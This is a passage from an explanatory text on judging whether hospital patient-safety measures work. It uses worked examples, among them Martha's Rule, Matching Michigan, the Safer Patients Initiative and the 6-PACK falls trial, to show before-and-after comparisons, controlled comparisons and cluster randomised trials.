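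The same evidence is much stronger if the team predicted it. A team that wrote down in advance that the first six monthly figures after the change would all fall below the old median had only a 1 in 64 chance (1.6 per cent) of being right by luck, provided the old median was a fair estimate.

A control chart has a centre line at the mean and a limit on each side, usually three standard deviations away. When events happen independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its mean. For a hospital that averages 16 falls a month, the standard deviation is 4, so the limits are 4 and 28. A month with 24 falls is within the range that chance produces, although it would worry the managers. A month with 30 is above the upper limit, so they should look for a cause.

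The square root is also why the chart is of little use for rare harm. If the average is nine falls a month or fewer, the lower limit is zero or below, so even a month with no falls cannot count as a signal. The surgical ward, with one serious error every two years, could keep a monthly chart for a decade and never see a point below the limit. It could plot the time between errors instead, but it would wait an average of two years for each new point.

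Even a clear signal shows only that something changed and roughly when. The safety measure may have caused the change, but three other explanations are common enough that an evaluator should check each one before giving the measure any credit.

### Regression to the mean

A group of hospitals might have 40 wards that each average 10 falls a year over the long run. In any one year, chance will spread their counts from about 4 to about 17, and the five wards with the most falls will average about 15. If the safety director sends a falls team to those five wards, they will average about 10 the next year, a drop of a third that would have happened without the team.

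Real wards do differ, so usually only part of the excess disappears. If r is the share of the variation between wards that persists from year to year, a ward's expected count next year is the group average plus r times the ward's distance from that average. For example, if r is 0.5 and the group average is 10, a ward with 16 falls this year has an expected count of 10 + 0.5 × 6, or 13, next year. The director could avoid most of the problem by choosing wards on one year's figures and using the following year as the baseline before sending in the team, but few directors would want to leave their worst wards alone for a year.

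The timing of a change can skew a before-and-after comparison in the same way as the choice of ward. The hospital introduced the coloured bands because a patient had nearly died, so the year before the change was certain to contain a serious error. The following year would probably have looked better even with the old labels.

The Camden Coalition, a group of healthcare providers in Camden, New Jersey, ran a programme for people who were often in hospital. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them after discharge, arranged their appointments and helped them get social support. Admissions fell after people enrolled, and the programme attracted wide attention as a way to improve care for these patients while saving money.

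*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 800 patients. In the group that received it, admissions fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after. They fell by a similar amount in the control group, which received usual care. In the programme group, 62.3 per cent of patients were readmitted within 180 days of leaving hospital, compared with 61.7 per cent in the control group.

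Patients could enter the trial only if they were in hospital and had been admitted at least one other time in the previous six months. The researchers therefore met most of them during an unusually bad spell, and many would have spent less time in hospital afterwards even without the programme. The programme may still have had some effect, since the trial's margin of error includes a reduction in readmissions of about six percentage points. But without a control group, the coalition could easily have credited its staff with the whole fall.

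### Improvement that was already under way

A secular trend is a change that happens everywhere, with or without the measure. In 1993, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston started a programme to standardise care for three kinds of surgery. Patients' average stay after surgery became substantially shorter, but so did stays at similar hospitals nearby that did not have the programme (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015, *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*). Stays had begun to shorten at both Brigham and the other hospitals before the programme started. Across the United States, the average hospital stay fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.8 days in 1995. Staff at the other hospitals said that competition had pushed them to become more efficient.

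Chen and colleagues call this a "rising tide", and they suspect that it is common in patient safety. A hospital is most likely to act on a problem when the newspapers, the regulator and the profession are all worried about it, and other hospitals are then acting on it too. In a trial of medical emergency teams, for example, results improved in hospitals both with and without the teams. A wider trend can also hide a benefit. If falls are rising everywhere because patients are older and frailer, a measure that keeps a hospital's falls level may be working well, even though its before-and-after figures show no improvement.

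A hospital can check its own records for a trend that began before the change. If patient falls had already been declining for two years, the fair comparison is with a continuation of that decline rather than with the average of the earlier years. National data are better still, because they show what happened elsewhere both before and after the change.

Figures can also improve because people count differently. Greater willingness to report can make a safer ward look worse, and less reporting can make a ward look safer than it is. If a hospital sets every ward a target for falls, some nurses may stop filling in forms for patients who slid gently to the floor. If the share of falls that staff record drops from 80 to 60 per cent, falls appear to have dropped by a quarter even if the actual number is unchanged. New software, a new definition or a different coding clerk can also raise or lower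 the figures. The hospital can check for this by comparing the reports with a measure that does not depend on them, such as the number of inpatients who have surgery for a broken hip.

These errors do not reliably cancel out. Benning cites an analysis of 45 meta-analyses of psychological, educational and behavioural programmes. It found larger effects in before-and-after studies than in controlled studies.

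### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in a London hospital. Her parents had repeatedly told staff they were worried, and in 2022 a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents campaigned for change, and in 2024 NHS England, which oversees England's health service, began to introduce Martha's Rule at 143 hospital sites. Under the rule, staff must ask patients or their families every day how the patient is doing. If a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding, the patient, a relative or a member of staff can call a separate team at any hour for an urgent review.

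NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports 12,301 calls between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 4,047 helped to identify a patient who was deteriorating rapidly, and 2,310 patients received a change in treatment. These changes included 524 "potentially life-saving" transfers to a higher level of care. Another 2,951 calls led staff to address clinical concerns such as delays in medication, and 3,054 helped to resolve problems with communication or discharge.

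Headlines soon referred to lives rather than transfers. Luck, in *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule*, reported the figures for the broadcaster LBC but gave 534 instead of 524. NHS England had already omitted "potentially" from the opening sentence of *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months*, which credits the helplines with "saving lives", although the only related figure is a count of 446 potentially life-saving transfers.

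The counts show that people use the helplines, that about a third of the calls concern a patient who is getting rapidly worse, and that the visiting team often changes the treatment. Of the 1,781 calls from staff, 61 per cent helped to identify acute deterioration, compared with 28 per cent of other calls. Martha's parents see the staff calls as evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge still affect care. This reading is reasonable, because a nurse who can get a response from the patient's own doctors has little need to call a second team.

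Nobody can tell from the published counts how many of the 524 patients would have died without the call. Suppose the ward would have noticed the deterioration in time for 70 per cent of them anyway, and that earlier transfer cut the risk of death by 10 percentage points for the others. The calls would then have saved 524 × 0.3 × 0.1 lives, or about 16. If the ward would have been too late for 90 per cent, and earlier transfer cut their risk by 50 points, the calls would have saved about 236. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but nothing in the published counts favours one over the other. The number of lives saved would equal the number of transfers only if every one of these patients would have died without the call and survived because of it.

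Call totals also grow as more hospitals join. *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports a monthly record of 1,678 calls in July 2026 and a total of more than 19,000. A wider roll-out would produce such a record regardless of how much good each call did.

An interim evaluation, *Martha's Rule in Action*, appeared alongside the figures for the first 18 months. It came from a Policy Research Unit of the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, and included a case study of three hospital trusts, a public survey and a review of existing evidence. Patients, families and staff felt that the scheme made their concerns more likely to be heard. The researchers also found barriers for people who might need it most, such as patients with cognitive impairments or limited English. About a third of the 2,047 people surveyed had heard of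 the scheme. The evaluation covered how hospitals introduced Martha's Rule and how people experienced it, and was not designed to find out whether fewer patients died.

The government and NHS England have nevertheless extended the scheme twice in 2026. On 24 June, after a review of maternity care in Nottingham found that staff ignored women and missed signs of deterioration, ministers promised to introduce it in all maternity and neonatal wards. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) mentions pilots in 15 settings but gives no results from them. In September, NHS England announced that all emergency departments would follow by March 2028. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* bases this on a pilot in seven trusts, which received 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026. About ten calls per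 trust is enough to find out whether the process is workable in a busy department, but far too few to detect a change in deaths.

There is a good case for acting this early. The coroner found that a patient would probably have lived if someone had acted on her deterioration sooner, which supports the idea that earlier action can save lives. The harm from an unnecessary call seems small, and the emergency departments in the pilot needed no additional clinical staff. If the scheme does save lives, some patients will die in each year of delay who could have been saved. Families also deserve to be heard, whatever the effect on death rates.

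The main argument against the expansion is that calls take up the response teams' time. While an experienced intensive care nurse handles an hour-long complaint about discharge, she is unavailable to another patient who may be sicker, and a count of calls does not include that patient. This is a reason to measure the effects carefully, but perhaps not a reason to wait. NHS England could have defended the expansion as a sensible precaution with unproven benefits, without suggesting that it already knew how many lives had been saved. It could also have chosen at random which hospitals started first, giving researchers a fair comparison without slowing the roll-out.

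NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, a three-year study, started in 2026. Researchers will use hospital and death records from 221 sites to analyse changes over time in deaths, length of stay, unplanned admissions to intensive care and days alive and out of hospital. In 16 trusts, they will also observe wards and interview patients and staff. The study will also cover costs, inequalities, unintended consequences and the workload of the teams that respond, including those who see patients without a Martha's Rule call.

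Some of these results will be hard to interpret. A rise in intensive care admissions could mean that staff now rescue patients earlier, or that more patients are deteriorating. Deaths may be falling for other reasons, and by the end of the study almost all acute hospitals will have the scheme, leaving few for comparison, although the different starting dates may help. The evaluation excludes maternity and neonatal care, so it will not test the extension that ministers announced in June. The roll-out to emergency departments should be complete before the three years are over.

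### When a before-and-after comparison is enough

An organisation's own figures are sometimes enough to show whether a safety measure reduced harm. Benning suggests judging them by how large and fast the change was, how plausibly the measure could have caused it, and whether other evidence agrees. Suppose a hospital has recorded about eight misconnected feeding tubes a month for three years, with no upward or downward trend. One weekend, it replaces all its tubes with a type that does not fit intravenous lines, and it records no misconnections over the next six months. At the old rate, it would have expected 48, and the probability of recording none would be e^(−48), so chance is not a serious explanation.

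Regression to the mean does not explain the fall in reports either, because the baseline covers three years rather than one bad month. A long-term trend would hardly take effect over a single weekend. Staff might have stopped reporting these incidents, but the hospital can check whether they still report others at the usual rate. The hospital has little need for a control group, because anyone can confirm the mechanism by trying to connect the tube.

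A fall from eight a month to six would be much less convincing, especially if it took a year and the hospital retrained its nurses during that time. Many safety measures have effects of about this size, if they have any. A before-and-after comparison may still be the only practical option, for instance when a government introduces a measure everywhere at once. The hospital should then at least collect enough earlier measurements to show whether the figures were already changing.

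A before-and-after comparison is poorly suited to judging the coloured bands, because serious errors on the ward are too rare to form a usable baseline and one of them prompted the change. The committee could better spend its time phoning a few hospitals that kept the old labels and asking how many patients were injured there over the same year.

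## Comparing with hospitals that did not make the change

Suppose the committee's phone calls lead to a proper comparison of 60 hospitals, 30 that have introduced coloured bands and 30 that have kept the old labels. All 60 count injuries from wrong drugs in the same way, for the year before the bands appeared and the year after.

| Injuries per 10,000 admissions | Year before | Year after | Change |
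|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with coloured bands | 30 | 21 | −9 |
| Hospitals with the old labels | 28 | 24 | −4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −5 |

This is a controlled before-and-after study, which economists call difference-in-differences. The evaluator takes the change in the hospitals that adopted the measure and subtracts the change in those that did not. Injuries fell by nine per 10,000 admissions in the hospitals that adopted the bands and by four in the others, so the evaluator estimates that the bands prevented five injuries per 10,000 admissions rather than nine.

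The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national campaign on drug errors. It also removes any fixed difference between them. If the adopters always treat sicker patients, their figures are higher in both years, but the change between years is not. Brown and Lilford (2008), in *Evaluating service delivery interventions to enhance patient safety*, consider this design much stronger than comparing two groups only after the change.

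The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the measure, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Here, the adopters would have gone from 30 injuries to 26 with the old labels. Nobody can observe that figure, but the evaluator can check whether injuries in the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If injuries among the future adopters were already falling by three a year more than elsewhere, three of the five prevented injuries probably have nothing to do with the bands. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more believable but don't prove it, because the adopters may also have hired more pharmacists in the month they introduced the bands.

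"The same amount" can also mean either the same number of injuries per 10,000 admissions or the same percentage. Suppose the hospitals with the old labels had started at 15 injuries per 10,000 admissions and fallen to 10.5. Both groups would then have cut injuries by 30 per cent, which suggests that the bands had no effect, yet subtracting one fall from the other would still suggest that the bands prevented 4.5 injuries per 10,000 admissions. This matters more when the groups start further apart, so the evaluator should decide before seeing the results whether to compare amounts or percentages.

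### Following both groups over time

With monthly figures, an evaluator can use an interrupted time series, which compares the level and slope of a series before and after a change. The simplest version fits two straight lines. If the measure starts after month 24, the expected count in month t is

a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − 24),

where D is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The old trend is b, c is the sudden jump when the measure starts, and d is the change in slope afterwards.

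Suppose a hospital has 80 − t falls in month t, a steady decline from 79 in month 1 to 56 in month 24. It then introduces a falls team, and the count immediately drops six below the old line and continues to decline at the same pace. The average was 67.5 falls a month over the first two years and 43.5 over the third, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 24 fewer falls a month. The old trend alone would have brought the third-year average down to 49.5, so the time series gives an effect of only six fewer falls a month (c = −6, d = 0).

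Brown and Lilford give an example from primary care in England, where quality was already improving before the government introduced financial incentives for doctors. They point out that even a long series of measurements cannot show what would have happened without the incentives, because something else may have changed in the month they were introduced.

A second series, from hospitals without the measure, helps with this. If falls at those hospitals also dropped by four in month 25, perhaps because every hospital received a new reporting form, the team's estimated effect shrinks from six fewer falls to two. The evaluator still needs the parallel-trends assumption, but can now examine it over 24 months instead of accepting it based on a single earlier year.

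### The Safer Patients Initiative

The Health Foundation, a British charity, launched the Safer Patients Initiative in 2004 as the UK's first major programme on patient safety. Four hospitals won places in the first phase through competitive bidding. Each received £775,000 to pay for changes and for 18 months of support from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US organisation. The programme aimed to halve the number of adverse events. It combined work with senior executives, training in plan-do-study-act cycles, and specific changes such as closer monitoring of patients who might be deteriorating.

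The evaluators compared these four hospitals with 18 others. They surveyed staff and patients, observed wards, and had independent reviewers read the records of more than 1,200 patients with acute respiratory disease. For the second phase, *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared nine participating hospitals with nine matched ones. The evaluators also looked at surgical records, infections, deaths in intensive care, and purchases of soap and hand rub.

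In the second phase, participating hospitals improved on many measures, but the comparison hospitals improved about as much. Staff in both groups recorded patients' breathing rates more often, and consumption of soap and alcohol hand rub rose sharply in both. Infections with *Clostridium difficile* and the resistant bacterium MRSA fell at similar rates. Some practices had little room to improve, since more than 94 per cent of surgical patients were already receiving antibiotics to prevent infection. Benning and colleagues acknowledge that they might have reached a different conclusion without the comparison hospitals.

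Accounts of the first phase differ slightly. The journal paper, *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (2011), links the programme with better monitoring of vital signs and a gain on one measure of staff opinion, but with no other additional improvement. The executive summary of the Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative phase one* (2011) says monitoring improved as much in the comparison hospitals, although the foreword says it improved less there. By all these accounts, the programme fell far short of halving harm.

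Four results show how much the subtraction can change the picture, and how little it can settle when the numbers are small.

| Result | Participating hospitals | Comparison hospitals | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one: adverse events per 100 patients | 6.2 to 3.7 | 2.9 to 4.8 | −4.4 |
| Phase one: deaths among patients reviewed | 16.5% to 12.9% | 11.4% to 16.3% | −8.5 points |
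| Phase two: use of a recommended pneumonia score | 2.0% to 41.7% | 1.9% to 21.4% | +20.2 points |
| Phase two: deaths among medical patients reviewed | 10.3% to 6.1% | 17.3% to 21.4% | −8.3 points |

The large fall in adverse events is based on few cases. The participating hospitals had 24 events before the change and 14 after, while the others had seven and 11. The evaluators' statistical model estimated the difference at −3.9 (99 per cent confidence interval −10.4 to 2.6), so harm may have fallen a great deal or risen a little. Reviewers also often disagreed about which patients had suffered an adverse event (kappa 0.25). The participating hospitals started at more than twice the rate of the others, so regression to the mean could explain part of the convergence.

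The divergence in deaths is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both phases and was statistically significant in the second (p = 0.043). But a rise in deaths at the comparison hospitals accounted for more than half of it in phase one and almost half in phase two, and not joining a safety programme is unlikely to have caused that rise. Reviewers in the second phase classed fewer than 8 per cent of deaths as avoidable. If that share held in the participating hospitals, preventing every avoidable death would have lowered their death rate of 10.3 per cent by less than one percentage point. Their rate actually fell by 4.2 points, so chance or a different mix of patients probably explains most of the fall.

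The programme may still have been worthwhile. The evaluators calculated that saving fewer than seven lives per hospital would have been enough to make the first phase good value, assuming each person saved lived five more years. Each hospital had hundreds of deaths a year, so no feasible study could detect such a small effect. The programme may also have worked better in intensive care or surgery, which the first evaluation did not cover. But many staff on the medical wards knew little about the programme, so a large undetected benefit there is unlikely.

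### Central-line infections in Michigan and England

A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein to give drugs or monitor a patient. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause an infection. Hospitals count these infections per 1,000 catheter-days. A catheter-day is one day that one patient has a line in place.

In the mid-2000s, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues ran a programme in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff were to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, avoid the vein in the groin and remove catheters as soon as possible. The programme also tried to change teamwork and culture, and social scientists later examined this part closely. The mean infection rate fell by 82 per cent, from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days. The study had no control group, but Brown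 and Lilford cite it as a case where a large effect can make an uncontrolled study convincing.

England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat the success. Its programme, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011, and 215 of the country's 223 intensive care units supplied data. The units joined in four groups, in an order the organisers planned but did not randomise. Each group first attended a training day on how to count infections and, some months later, another on how to prevent them. The groups still waiting could therefore serve as a comparison for those that had started.

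In adult units, the infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months, a drop of 60 per cent. Several findings cast doubt on whether the programme caused this drop, which a before-and-after study would have counted as a success. Each new group entered the programme with an infection rate close to what the previous group had reached after its training. The decline did not speed up once a group had learned the prevention methods, and units that attended both training days did no better than the rest. The programme did not target infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care, but these fell in parallel.

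Results from children's units fit this pattern. *Generalisability and Cost-Impact of Antibiotic-Impregnated Central Venous Catheters* examined 16 of these units and found that the risk-adjusted rate of bloodstream infection declined steadily from 2003 to 2012. The decline began about six years before Matching Michigan.

One interpretation is that the programme added little. English hospitals were already under intense pressure to reduce infections. The Department of Health had issued guidance on central lines in 2007, many hospitals were already using chlorhexidine, and alcohol hand rub was available everywhere. MRSA bloodstream infections fell by 22 per cent nationally over the same two years. Chen and colleagues include Matching Michigan among the studies in which general improvement across hospitals probably hid any difference between those that started early and those that started late.

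The other interpretation is that the ideas worked but had already spread. The Michigan results were famous, and the English organisers put the prevention methods on a public website at the start. Units in the waiting groups could adopt them before joining the programme, and some may have tried harder because they knew their turn was coming. If so, a comparison with the waiting units would underestimate the programme's effect.

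If the training added nothing, another country could save the money, but if the waiting units improved because they had copied the programme, a country that skipped it might miss the benefit. Infections from outside intensive care fell in parallel. This favours a wider trend, since the programme was aimed at intensive care staff, but it doesn't rule out copying. The evaluators had no measure of how many units had adopted each practice, or when, so they could not trace how the methods spread.

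The researchers also could not rule out that units had changed how they looked for infections. Each unit counted its own, and in a check of 17 units, the number of blood cultures ranged from 4.8 to 39.6 per 100 patient-days. A unit that takes fewer cultures will find fewer infections. External reviewers agreed with the units' classification of 94 per cent of the positive cultures they checked, but they could not detect infections missed because no culture was taken. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later surveillance paper, describes the 60 per cent fall as following both the interventions and system-wide changes, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

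England's experience weakens the case for crediting the whole Michigan result to the programme, but does not overturn it. If the Michigan units had matched England's 60 per cent reduction without any programme, their infection rate would have fallen from 7.7 to about 3.1. The further drop to 1.4 would still be a 55 per cent reduction. This assumption is hypothetical, and the wider trend in Michigan could have been larger or smaller. The English result concerns the added effect of a national training programme, and does not show that clean skin and sterile drapes fail to prevent infections.

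### The Partnership for Patients

In 2011, the US government launched the Partnership for Patients, a much larger programme that paid networks of hospitals to spread safety methods. It aimed to reduce preventable harm in hospitals by 40 per cent by the end of 2013. Officials soon announced large improvements, with thousands of lives and billions of dollars saved.

Pronovost and the health policy researcher Ashish Jha disputed these claims in 2014 in *Did Hospital Engagement Networks Actually Improve Care?* They objected that the government had compared figures from before and after the programme without a concurrent control group, which Pronovost's own Michigan study had also lacked. The networks could also define their own measures, with little control over data quality, and the evaluation had not been independently peer reviewed. Pronovost and Jha accepted that care might have improved,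 but argued that the published evidence could not show that it had, or that the programme was responsible.

The government's main defence was a national estimate that did not rely on the networks' own figures. In December 2014, AHRQ reported, largely from a review of patient records, that hospital-acquired conditions had fallen from 145 per 1,000 discharges in 2010 to 121 in 2013. It estimated that hospitals had avoided about 50,000 deaths and $12 billion in costs over three years. AHRQ acknowledged that the precise causes were not fully understood, and noted that the improvement coincided not only with the Partnership but also with payment incentives, public reporting and technical help for hospitals.

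The national record review answers the objection about the networks' measures better than the one about cause. It can show that harm fell, but most large US hospitals had joined the programme, so there was no obvious comparison group. The figures for deaths and costs are weaker still, because AHRQ multiplied the number of conditions avoided by earlier research estimates of the deaths and costs each condition causes. If the fall in harm was real, patients benefited, but the savings came from everything hospitals did in those years, including what they would have done without the Partnership.

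HHS OIG's record reviews, by contrast, found that the rate of harm hardly changed between 2008 and 2018. They used a different definition and different years, so they do not directly contradict AHRQ, but they are a reason to be cautious about how large and lasting the national improvement was.

### Cardiac surgery and a borrowed control group

Finding a control group need not be expensive if the hospitals already send their figures to the same database. Hsu, Kosinski and colleagues found one this way in *Using a society database to evaluate a patient safety collaborative*, which studied a US programme that aimed to reduce three kinds of infection after heart surgery and improve teamwork between operating rooms, intensive care and wards. The programme's original evaluation, which had no comparison group, showed fewer surgical-site and central-line infections after two years, followed by a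 rebound in the third.

All 15 hospitals that had signed up also reported to the Society of Thoracic Surgeons. The researchers used propensity-score matching to choose 52 comparison hospitals from about 860 other members. They estimated each hospital's probability of joining the programme from 31 characteristics, including its size, staffing and services, and matched each participant with up to four hospitals that had a similar probability. Four of the 15 had dropped out before the work began, but the researchers kept them in the main analysis because excluding them could have made the programme look more effective than it was.

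Pneumonia among patients on ventilators fell from 1.90 to 0.76 per 100 cases in the programme hospitals, and from 1.87 to 1.35 in the matched hospitals. Surgical-site infections fell from 0.76 to 0.65 in the programme hospitals, but from 0.95 to 0.55 in the matched hospitals. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the programme showed no clear advantage in length of stay or deaths. Hospitals that followed the programme closely did no better than the rest.

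After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of pneumonia fell by 40 per cent more in the programme hospitals, but the confidence interval runs from a 75 per cent advantage to a 45 per cent disadvantage. The programme may therefore have prevented many cases or none. This interval is too wide to support Hsu and colleagues' conclusion that the programme was statistically equivalent to the feedback reports that all members of the society receive. To show equivalence, they would have needed an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that mattered to patients.

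The study also lets readers check the parallel-trends assumption, because it divides the two years before the programme into four periods. By one of the later periods, the odds of surgical-site infection in the programme hospitals, relative to the other hospitals, had risen to 2.1 times their level in the first period. In another, the relative odds of death were 38 per cent lower than in the first. Both changes were statistically significant, although no hospital had started the programme. With eight measures and three comparisons for each, chance would probably produce one or two such results, so they do not show that the groups were following different trends. But chance could also produce differences this large after a programme begins.

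### Hospitals that volunteer, and hospitals that copy

Matching can balance only what someone has recorded. A database may show how many beds, nurses and operations a hospital has, but not that its chief surgeon has spent two years demanding fewer infections. Hospitals with such surgeons are more likely to join a safety programme, and more likely to improve without one. In the coloured-band example, suppose the adopters would have reduced injuries by seven per 10,000 admissions through their own efforts, while the other hospitals managed four. The bands would then have prevented two injuries per 10,000 admissions, but subtracting the other hospitals' reduction from the adopters' would still give five.

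The comparison hospitals may be unusual too. Chen and colleagues describe an evaluation of a programme for US clinics that treat people with HIV. The share of patients with adequate control of the virus rose from 41 to 52 per cent in participating clinics and from 44 to 50 per cent in the comparison clinics, a difference that chance could explain. But only 25 of the 40 clinics selected for comparison supplied enough data. If the other 15 were doing worse, leaving them out made the comparison group look better than it was and the programme's benefit look smaller.

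The estimate also shrinks when comparison hospitals copy the measure. Suppose coloured bands prevent ten injuries per 10,000 admissions wherever nurses use them. If 80 per cent of the adopting hospitals use them properly, and 40 per cent of the comparison hospitals have started using them without the evaluator's knowledge, the difference between the two groups will be (0.8 − 0.4) × 10, or four injuries per 10,000 admissions. The evaluator would report less than half of the true effect, even though every figure in the study was correct.

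Chen and colleagues suggest ways to tell copying from a wider trend. A wider trend is more likely if hospitals outside the study also improved, or if both groups were already improving before the programme began. Copying is the better explanation if comparison hospitals adopted parts of the programme after learning about it from participants. In the second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative, the researchers chose the comparison hospitals afterwards and used existing records, so those hospitals did not know at the time that they were in a study. They were therefore unlikely to have copied participants, though hospitals in both groups could have read the same national guidance.

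A real effect can still be visible when hospitals are improving generally. In one evaluation of team training for operating-room staff, the annual death rate after surgery fell by 7 per cent in the comparison group, and the hospitals with the training still did significantly better. But most of the programmes discussed here had smaller effects, if any, and a modest difference in enthusiasm between the two groups could create or conceal an effect that small.

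The committee can ask the hospitals with the old labels what else they changed that year, and leave out any that bought coloured bands. The hospitals that adopted the bands don't know how much they would have improved without them. Drawing lots to decide which hospitals get the bands would let the committee estimate this from the other hospitals, though those hospitals could still buy their own.

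## Randomised trials of safety measures

Suppose the committee persuades all 60 hospitals to draw lots before any buys coloured bands. Thirty hospitals get the bands, and the other 30 keep the old labels for a year. Perhaps 20 hospitals have a chief surgeon already determined to reduce drug errors. Most of those 20 may choose the bands if hospitals decide for themselves, but if they draw lots, each group gets ten of the 20 on average, and between seven and 13 in more than nine draws out of ten. Drawing lots balances everything else that affects injuries in the same way, including factors that matching cannot balance because nobody has recorded them.

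Regression to the mean and secular trends also affect both groups alike, so they no longer bias the comparison in favour of the bands. The groups can still differ somewhat by chance, but a confidence interval allows for that.

Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so the groups in a small trial can easily be unbalanced. If six hospitals are randomly split into two groups of three, and two of them have a determined chief surgeon, there is a 40 per cent chance that those two end up in the same group. Random assignment also does not prevent nurses who know they are in a trial from reporting more errors.

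### Why trials assign whole wards

The Camden trial could randomise individual patients because each patient received separate visits. Most safety measures are harder to assign patient by patient. A nurse cannot sensibly use banded vials for one patient and plain vials for the next, and if she learns to read labels more carefully, she will do so for everyone. Researchers therefore often run a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole wards, practices or hospitals by chance.

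This makes the trial larger. Patients on the same ward have the same nurses and the same drug cupboard, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and each additional patient from that ward adds less information than a patient from somewhere else. The design effect is the factor by which the number of patients has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here, m is the number of patients per cluster, and ICC is the intracluster correlation coefficient, which measures how strongly outcomes within a cluster are correlated. If the ICC is 0, outcomes on the same ward are no more alike than outcomes on different wards. If it is 1, all patients on a ward have the same outcome, so observing a second patient adds no information.

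Suppose 1 per cent of patients suffer a certain injury and a measure might halve that. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. If they assign individuals, the number they need in each arm (each of the two groups) is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

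where p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.005. This gives about 4,700 patients per arm. If they assign wards of 500 patients with an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or 5.99, and they need about 28,000 patients per arm.

| Patients per ward | ICC | Design effect | Patients per arm | Wards per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.001 | 1.50 | 7,000 | 14 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 5.99 | 28,000 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.99 | 51,000 | 52 |
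| 100 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 9,300 | 93 |

Following each ward for twice as long, which doubles its patients from 500 to 1,000, reduces the number of wards needed by only four per arm. With an ICC of 0.01, no amount of extra time would bring that number below about 47 per arm. A trial that is too small therefore usually needs more wards, which are harder to recruit than patients. The researchers also have to guess the ICC before they start, and if they guess 0.001 when it is actually 0.01, they will have only a quarter of the wards they need.

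### A falls programme that changed practice but not falls

The Northern Hospital in Melbourne developed 6-PACK, a programme to prevent falls on wards where patients stay only a few days. On every shift, nurses score each patient's risk of falling. Those at high risk get a warning sign and at least one of five other measures: supervision in the bathroom, regular trips to the toilet, a walking aid within reach, a very low bed, or an alarm on the bed or chair. A nine-year observational study of 271,095 patients at one hospital indicated that fewer patients were injured after the programme began.

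Barker, Morello and colleagues (2016), in *6-PACK programme to decrease fall injuries in acute hospitals*, tested the programme on 24 wards at six Australian hospitals. They paired the wards, and a statistician randomly assigned one ward in each pair to use 6-PACK for a year. They designed the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction in injuries. They expected about 1,000 admissions per ward and an intracluster correlation coefficient of 0.001, which gives a design effect of 2. To count falls, assessors read patients' records every day, asked ward managers about the previous 24 hours, and searched the incident reports each month.

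The 6-PACK wards had 7.46 falls per 1,000 bed-days, and the other wards had 7.03. After adjustment for clustering, the 6-PACK wards' rate was 1.04 times that of the others (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.37). Injury rates were 2.33 and 2.53 per 1,000 bed-days, with an adjusted ratio of 0.96 (0.72 to 1.27).

Poor delivery is unlikely to explain this result. Nurses on the 6-PACK wards used the programme's components three times as often as nurses on the other wards, where use stayed at its earlier level. The researchers measured this for only eight of the 12 months because the money ran out, but they saw no sign of a decline. They also had no obvious motive to find fault with the programme, since one of them worked at the hospital that developed it.

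Barker and colleagues conclude that 6-PACK was ineffective, but the confidence interval for injuries runs from a 28 per cent reduction to a 27 per cent increase. They cite a meta-analysis in which similar programmes reduced the odds of a fall by about 10 per cent, enough to prevent one fall every six weeks on a ward with 30 beds. Their trial would probably have missed a benefit of that size. Still, a hospital could reasonably decide that one fewer fall every six weeks, if that, does not justify the time nurses spend on risk scores, signs and alarms. Barker and colleagues would keep the help with toilets and walking aids, which patients need anyway.

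### Medical emergency teams, and what a null result means

Patients who have a cardiac arrest on a general ward have often been getting worse for hours. A medical emergency team is a group of clinicians, usually from intensive care or the emergency department, whom ward staff can call as soon as a patient meets certain criteria. The teams that answer Martha's Rule calls do similar work. Small, single-hospital or non-randomised studies had suggested that medical emergency teams prevented deaths.

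The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as usual. The first group spent four months teaching staff when to call the team, using lectures, videos, posters and criteria attached to identity badges. For the next six months, the investigators counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

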